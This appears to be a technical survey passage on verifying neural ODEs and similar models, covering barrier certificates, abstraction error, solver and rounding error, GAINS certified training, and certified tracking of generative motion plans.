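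Set propagation makes a new abstraction at each time step by linearising the network's dynamics around the current set. The linearisation error falls with the square of the set's width as the set shrinks. The verification tool sets the times at which the model changes, whereas a hybrid automaton changes modes whenever a trajectory crosses a boundary between them. But set propagation discards its linear models after use, so a different initial set requires new ones.

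Local error bounds also make it possible to verify the small discs. On the circle of radius 0.1, neither coordinate exceeds 0.1, and replacing tanh z by z introduces an error of less than 0.0002 per component. The left-hand side of the robust condition is then about −0.02. In general, the error on a circle of radius r is at most 0.5(r − tanh r) per component, which is small enough for the condition to hold at every radius. The same linear N therefore works for all the discs if the error bound varies with the state, and a barrier needs that bound only on its zero level.

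For neural abstractions with several modes, bounding the error separately in each mode provided part of this benefit. With the piecewise constant template on the system Non-Lipschitz 2, this reduced the average error from 1.89 to 1.20 and the reachability time from 16 seconds to 8, while certification took only about a third of a second longer. With the affine template, the time fell by a smaller proportion, from 54 seconds to 40. These two averages exclude failed runs, so they cover partly different sets of runs.

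### When an abstraction is worth the extra error

If B satisfies the robust condition for N, it also satisfies the ordinary condition for f. The abstraction therefore can't certify a barrier that an exact check of f would reject, but it may make the check require less computation. When f is a large network and N a small one, a solver handles fewer neurons at once. The error bound also stays valid when B changes, so it needs to be proved only once, even if a training loop tests many candidates. If the robust condition fails at some state, the verifier can evaluate ∇B · f there. A negative value means the abstraction may be too coarse at that point, and a tighter local bound may be enough to continue.

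Reachability tools may lose precision when applied directly to f. Flow* failed on the exponential benchmark, but the abstraction succeeded. The abstract model has more behaviours than the original, so its exact reachable set is larger, but its simpler equation can lead to a smaller computed enclosure.

An abstraction saves more time when it is reused. Once the affine abstraction of the previous section's neural ODE had been built, SpaceEx took 0.04 seconds to analyze it, while Flow* took 205 seconds on the original. Each further initial set in the same region would save almost all of those 205 seconds, provided that the abstraction's looser enclosures were still small enough to prove safety.

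An abstraction also lets us use tools designed for systems with disturbances. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) takes this approach in discrete time for a controller that repeatedly solves an optimisation problem. A network approximates the controller's commands with an error of at most ε, which the designer chooses in advance. If the next state changes by at most L times any change in the command, the network's error acts as a disturbance of at most Lε on the state. Existing robust control methods can then guarantee safety with the network in the loop.

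When the dynamics are non-Lipschitz, abstraction has an advantage over Taylor models and linearisation, which need derivatives. It has no such advantage over barrier certificates, because the strict barrier condition uses only the values of f. In the four-dimensional water tank, the first level obeys dx₀/dt = 0.2 − √x₀ and starts between 0 and 0.01. At x₀ = 0.1 its velocity is about −0.12, so the barrier B = x₀ − 0.1 proves that the level never exceeds 0.1, even though the slope of √x₀ is infinite at zero. An abstraction that matched this velocity exactly but had an error bound of 0.2, the average per component in the affine experiments, could not prove the same limit. A neural ODE with finite weights and the usual activations is Lipschitz, so this reason for abstracting does not apply to it.

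The number of modes limits the precision of an abstraction represented as a hybrid automaton. The example's linear model has one mode and an error of 0.12, while the nine-mode model in the previous section has an error of 0.0065. Abate and colleagues note that tools for hybrid automata target models that rarely have more than a hundred modes, and that Flow* has difficulty with the number of modes in their automata. Mixed monotonicity and barrier checks can work on N without listing its modes, so they could use a larger network with a smaller error. However, the bounds from these methods loosen as the network grows, and none of these studies measures whether the smaller error would make up for the looser bounds.

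## From the exact equation to the running system

Most of the proofs so far concern exact solutions of dx/dt = f(x). A deployed model runs a numerical solver that only approximates those solutions, and many verifiers also use approximate arithmetic. If the equation describes a vehicle or another machine, the machine's actual motion also differs from the model's. The running system can therefore be unsafe even when the proof about the equation is correct.

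### Steps that leave an invariant set

The disc of radius 0.9 is forward invariant for the small example, so the exact trajectory from (0.8, 0) never leaves it. Euler's method with step length h repeats the update x ↦ x + h f(x). With h = 3, the first step from (0.8, 0) lands at about (−1.6, −1.0), outside the disc. The second lands at (2.06, 3.37), well inside the unsafe set, and later steps keep moving farther out.

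Short steps keep the disc invariant. In the example, each Euler step gives

(1 − h)x + 0.5h (tanh x₂, −tanh x₁).

The vector in the last brackets is never longer than x, so a step multiplies the distance from the origin by at most |1 − h| + 0.5h. This factor is at most 1 for every h up to 4/3. If the velocities were 100 times larger, the corresponding factor would be at most 1 only for h up to about 0.013.

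At h = 1.8 the failure is less obvious. Close to the origin, each step increases the distance from it by about 20 per cent, while far from the origin the steps lead back inwards. The computed states therefore keep circling the origin, although every exact trajectory converges to it. Starting from (0.8, 0), they reach x₁ ≈ 1.03 on the fifth step. *The Evolution of Computer-Assisted Proof In Analysis* (2026) warns that a learned model can have such spurious attractors even if it follows a flow accurately over short intervals.

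A proof about the exact flow carries over to the solver if the enclosure stays farther from the unsafe set than the solver's total error. The solver's tolerance setting doesn't bound this total, because it limits only an estimate of the error in a single step. *DeNOTS* (2024) notes that the total error can grow exponentially, and proves that it does not accumulate in a class of stable neural ODEs. The small example is stable in this sense. According to the bounds from the residual-network comparison, each Euler step of length 0.1 adds an error of at most 0.009 and multiplies earlier errors by at most 0.95, so the total is at most 0.009/(1 − 0.95) = 0.18, however long the run.

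Solver error matters most for a classifier, because the solver's output determines the label. When a neural ODE only models a machine, the machine doesn't run the solver, so a proof about the exact equation needs a bound on the model's error instead.

### A graph of possible step sequences

With a fixed step length, a solver's computation is an ordinary feed-forward network that contains several copies of f, so existing network verifiers can analyse it. But most solvers adapt the step length to the state. They compute each step with two methods of different accuracy and divide the difference between the results by the tolerance. If this ratio is δ, the next step length is hδ^(−1/p), where h is the current step length and p is the order of the method. A box of inputs then leads to a continuous range of step lengths, which bound propagation cannot handle.

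Zeqiri, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Certified Training and Robustness Verification of Neural ODEs*, changed the solver to make it verifiable. Their tool, GAINS, allows only three responses to δ:

- If δ ≤ 2^(−p), accept the step and double the length of the next one.
- If δ lies between 2^(−p) and 1, accept the step and keep the length.
- If δ > 1, halve the length and repeat the step.

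This solver needs at most twice as many steps as an ordinary adaptive solver, provided the ordinary one never changes its step length by more than a factor of two from one step to the next.

The number of possible step sequences still grows exponentially with the integration time. GAINS avoids listing them by building a graph whose nodes are pairs (t, h) of a time and the next step length. Suppose the integration runs from 0 to 1 and the first step length is ½. If the bounds on δ allow both acceptance and rejection, the graph branches from (0, ½) to (½, ½) and (0, ¼). A rejected step at (½, ½) leads to (½, ¼), and so do two accepted steps of length ¼ from time 0. The two sequences merge at (½, ¼), which stores a single box containing the states from both.

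For a minimum step of 0.02 and an integration time of 1, as in the image experiments, Zeqiri and colleagues' formula gives at most 282 nodes and about 40,000 steps between them. The number of steps to analyse grows roughly with the square of the integration time.

Boxes alone are loose, so GAINS also traces linear bounds backwards from the final state to the input. Where two branches meet on the way back, it may have two upper bounds, u₁ and u₂, on the same quantity. A single sound bound has to lie above both, and

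max(u₁, u₂) = u₁ + ReLU(u₂ − u₁).

The verifier can reuse its existing linear bound for ReLU here. Solving a linear program instead gave tighter results in up to 75 dimensions, but took about 100,000 times as long.

### What GAINS certified

The ODE block in the image classifiers has 512 states and ReLU neurons, so it is large and nonlinear. The table shows results for the first 1,000 MNIST test images, averaged over three training runs. Pixel values lie between 0 and 1, and a perturbation can change every pixel by the stated amount.

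| Training | Clean accuracy | Under attack, 0.1 | Certified, 0.1 | Under attack, 0.2 | Certified, 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.8% | 23.2% | 0% | 0.3% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 99.2% | 95.4% | 0% | 59.4% | 0% |
| GAINS, for changes up to 0.11 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 21.4% | 0.2% |
| GAINS, for changes up to 0.22 | 91.8% | 88.5% | 86.8% | 84.5% | 79.7% |

A change of 0.1 is 25.5 on the 0 to 255 scale. The star-set experiments of Manzanas Lopez and colleagues allowed changes of at most 2 on that scale when every pixel could vary, and they used linear ODE blocks. Much of GAINS's success comes from its training method, which sends boxes through a few sampled step sequences and penalises wide or wrong outputs. Without this training, the verifier certified nothing, even for the adversarially trained network that resisted attacks on 95.4 per cent of images.

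On FashionMNIST, GAINS certified 62.5 per cent of images against pixel changes of up to 0.1. Its accuracy on unaltered images was 75.1 per cent, compared with 88.6 per cent for ordinary training. The paper claims that the method scales to CIFAR-10, where it certified 57.1 per cent of images, but that test allowed changes of at most 0.001. This is about a quarter of one grey level, too small for an 8-bit image file to store.

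Zeqiri and colleagues also predicted hospital patients' measurements 24 hours ahead. They counted a prediction as robust if no permitted change to the inputs raised its error by more than 10 per cent plus 0.01. Inputs could change by up to 0.1, and most features have a standard deviation of 1. GAINS certified 89.4 per cent of predictions as robust, compared with 0 per cent for ordinary training, but raised the average error from 0.512 to 0.537.

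To test whether the solver's adaptation matters, they searched for perturbations that change its step sequence. At a perturbation size of 0.1, they found one for 98.9 per cent of images with ordinary training and for 65 to 73 per cent with GAINS. A different sequence may still produce the same label, but a verifier that assumes the clean image's sequence would be analysing the wrong computation.

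The certificates hold for one solver with one set of settings. A developer who changes the tolerance, the first step length or the solver has to verify the network again. The certificates also don't show that the solver is accurate. If retrying a rejected step would require a length below the minimum, the solver reports that it will miss its tolerance and accepts every later step without checking it. GAINS can still certify the label in that case, because the label depends on what the solver computes and not on the exact flow.

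Later work has not settled on either object. Sayed and colleagues' 2026 comparison of verification tools leaves out GAINS and covers only methods for the exact flow and its relation to a residual network. *Improving the robustness of neural ODEs with minimal weight perturbation* (2025) adjusts a network's weights so that the flow amplifies perturbations less. It describes ensuring that the solver preserves this stability as a key challenge, but its analysis assumes that the solver does.

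### Rounding inside the verifier

Computers store numbers with limited digits and normally round each result to the nearest number they can store, so a computed upper bound can be slightly below the true one. Outward rounding prevents this by rounding lower bounds down and upper bounds up. With three significant digits, for instance, 1/3 becomes the interval from 0.333 to 0.334. Multiplying it by 3 gives the interval from 0.999 to 1.01, which still contains 1.

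Validated integration combines outward rounding with a bound on the solver's error. Take one step of length 0.1 from (0.8, 0) in the small example. The guess-and-check test of the zonotope methods confirms that the trajectory stays in the box 0.7 ≤ x₁ ≤ 0.81, −0.05 ≤ x₂ ≤ 0.01 during the step. The integrator then bounds the second-order term, ½h²J(x)f(x), over this box and adds it to the Euler step. For x₁ this gives

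0.8 − 0.08 + [0.0026, 0.0036] = [0.7226, 0.7236].

The plain Euler value, 0.72, lies outside this interval.

Interval arithmetic can hide the contraction that makes a system easy to verify. For x between 0.6 and 0.8, the expression x − 0.1x lies between 0.54 and 0.72. Evaluating its two terms separately gives the interval from 0.52 to 0.74, because the calculation treats the two occurrences of x as independent. The interval's width should shrink from 0.20 to 0.18, but the computed width grows to 0.22. Over many steps, the computed enclosure grows without bound even though the system is converging. Validated integrators therefore rearrange such expressions or use the richer sets described in earlier sections.

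Rounding error is usually much smaller than solver error, since double precision keeps about 16 significant digits. But developers often run neural networks in single precision, which keeps about seven digits, or in even lower precision. A proof that uses exact or double-precision weights then needs an extra error margin to cover the difference.

### The tolerance of dReal

The SMT solver dReal also works with a numerical tolerance, δ. When it searches for states with B(x) = 0 and Ḃ(x) ≥ 0, it relaxes the conditions roughly to |B(x)| ≤ δ and Ḃ(x) ≥ −δ. This tolerance can cause false alarms but not false proofs, provided the solver's internal interval computations are sound.

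The tolerance δ only needs to be small enough for the available margin. For the disc in the example, Ḃ is at most −1.5(x₁² + x₂²). Where |B| ≤ δ, that bound is at most −1.5(0.81 − δ), which is below −δ when δ < 0.486. No state then satisfies even the relaxed conditions, so dReal must return a proof.

Tolerance to disturbances has to be part of the formula. A proof with δ = 0.001 does not mean that the system tolerates a disturbance of 0.001, because dReal may correctly give either answer when the original conditions have no solution but the relaxed ones do.

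### What TNODEV's soundness assumes

A SAFE verdict from TNODEV relies on the exact solution of the embedding system, which TNODEV only approximates. Sayed and colleagues call TNODEV a sound verifier, but in practice the verdict is sound only if the solver's error is smaller than the distance between the computed box and the edge of the safe set. The published algorithm doesn't check this condition.

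The small example shows how the argument can fail. One Euler step of length 0.1 on the embedding system gives an upper bound of 0.7250 for x₁. The trajectory from the corner (0.8, 0.1) has x₁ ≈ 0.7276 at that time, so it lies outside the computed box. A tool that used this step would wrongly confirm that x₁ stays below 0.726. More accurate solvers make much smaller errors, but the cartpole benchmark starts from a box only 0.0002 wide, so even a small error could matter there.

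A repair need not cost much. The corners l and u don't have to solve the embedding system exactly. The argument that trajectories cannot cross the faces of the box works for any curves with

dl/dt ≤ g(l, u) and du/dt ≥ g(u, l).

A tool can therefore move the faces outwards slightly faster than the equations require and use interval arithmetic to check these inequalities along the computed curves. In the example, a margin of 0.06 in each velocity is enough for a single Euler step, raising the upper bound to 0.731, which is above the true maximum. The tool could also use validated integration, which would have little initial uncertainty to enlarge because the embedding system starts from a single point.

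### When the model is not the machine

Suppose a machine's state x changes at rate F(x), and a neural ODE with vector field f approximates it. If ‖F(x) − f(x)‖ ≤ ε throughout a region, the neural ODE with an added disturbance of size up to ε is an abstraction of the machine there. A safety proof that allows for any such disturbance therefore also applies to the machine as long as it stays in the region.

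In the example, Ḃ is at most −1.215 on the boundary of the disc of radius 0.9, and the gradient of B has length 1.8 there. By the robust barrier condition, the machine is therefore safe for all time if its velocity differs from the model's by less than 1.215/1.8 = 0.675 everywhere on that boundary.

Test error does not provide such a bound because it is an average over a sample. If a model's error is 10 at ten of 10,000 test states and zero at the others, its average error is only 0.01. Test states also usually come from recorded runs, while the barrier condition must hold on the whole boundary of the safe set, which the machine may never have approached in normal operation. A new controller can also take the machine to states that no recording contains.

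The largest error measured in a test bounds the error everywhere only if something limits how much the error can grow between the tested states. Suppose engineers measure the machine's velocity on a grid of 324 points, spaced 0.1 apart, in the square from −0.9 to 0.9. Every state in the square is within 0.071 of a measured one. If the largest measured error is 0.1, and the error changes by at most 4 per unit of distance, it stays below 0.1 + 4 · 0.071, or about 0.38, everywhere in the square. This is less than 0.675, so the proof applies to the machine.

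The number 4 must come from knowledge of the machine, because measurements at separate points cannot rule out an abrupt change between them. If a wheel starts to slip or a leg hits the ground, there may be no such number. The measurements also have errors, which the bound must include. In twelve dimensions, the same spacing would require about 10¹⁵ measurements.

### A planner too large to enclose

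A generative motion planner takes a start, a goal and sometimes an image or a written instruction, and produces a path for a robot. In *Formal Safety Verification and Refinement for Generative Motion Planners*, Nath, Yin and Chou (2025) found one of their planners too large to verify directly. It integrates a neural ODE with three hidden layers of 256 neurons, and the computed enclosure of its reachable set grew without bound, although the simulated trajectories stayed bounded. In a separate comparison, larger controllers imitated expert data better and had smaller true reachable sets, but their computed enclosures were larger.

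Nath and colleagues avoided the problem by verifying how the robot follows a plan, not how the planner produces one. Once the planner has generated a path p₁, p₂, …, p_K, the path is a fixed list of points. A small network π then steers the robot along it:

u_k = π(p_(k+1) − x_k, …, p_(k+N) − x_k),

where x_k is the robot's state at step k, u_k is the command, and N is the number of upcoming points that the controller takes into account. In most experiments π had two hidden layers of eight neurons each. The planner can have millions of parameters without affecting the verification, because only its output enters the calculation.

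The verifier links all 100 time steps into one function of the initial state and the disturbances. It computes linear bounds on this function as a whole, which avoids fitting a new box after every step. If every resulting box avoids the obstacles and the last one lies in the goal region, the robot reaches the goal safely from every permitted initial state. Verification took 52 to 101 seconds for a ground robot and about 36 minutes for a quadcopter with 12 state variables. In some tests, a learned network with three layers of 64 neurons replaced the equations of motion, and the boxes remained tight enough.

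The certificate covers one plan at a time, so Nath and colleagues build a library of certified plans in advance. During operation, the planner proposes a new plan and the robot follows the closest one in the library. If the planner has a 10 per cent chance of producing a plan close enough to a given certifiable one, there is at least a 95 per cent chance that 30 draws will include such a plan. This result assumes that the robot moves without disturbances.

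In tests with a simplified quadcopter, 78.5 per cent of 126 plans from a diffusion model were safe when executed directly, and 94.4 per cent with the tracking controller. The method reaches 100 per cent by discarding plans it can't certify. In another test, a million random simulations produced only seven collisions, and the enclosure overlapped the obstacle. Only the simulated collisions showed that a collision was possible, although the paper presents the overlap as proof.

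The guarantee still depends on how well the calculation matches the robot. Nath and colleagues assume the disturbance bound is known, and mention that one could estimate it from data. For the simplified quadcopter, they allowed disturbances of up to 0.25 with the known equations but only 0.01 with the learned ones. The proof for the learned equations covers a real quadcopter only if the learned model's error stays within 0.01. A physical ground robot stayed inside its computed enclosures, which supports the assumed bound for those runs but doesn't prove it for others.

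The proof also covers only the discrete time steps. The ground robot's equations use Euler steps of 0.1 seconds, so the disturbance bound has to include the Euler error as well. At a speed of one metre per second, the robot can be up to 5 centimetres from its position at the nearest checked time. Enlarging every obstacle by that distance would cover the motion between steps.
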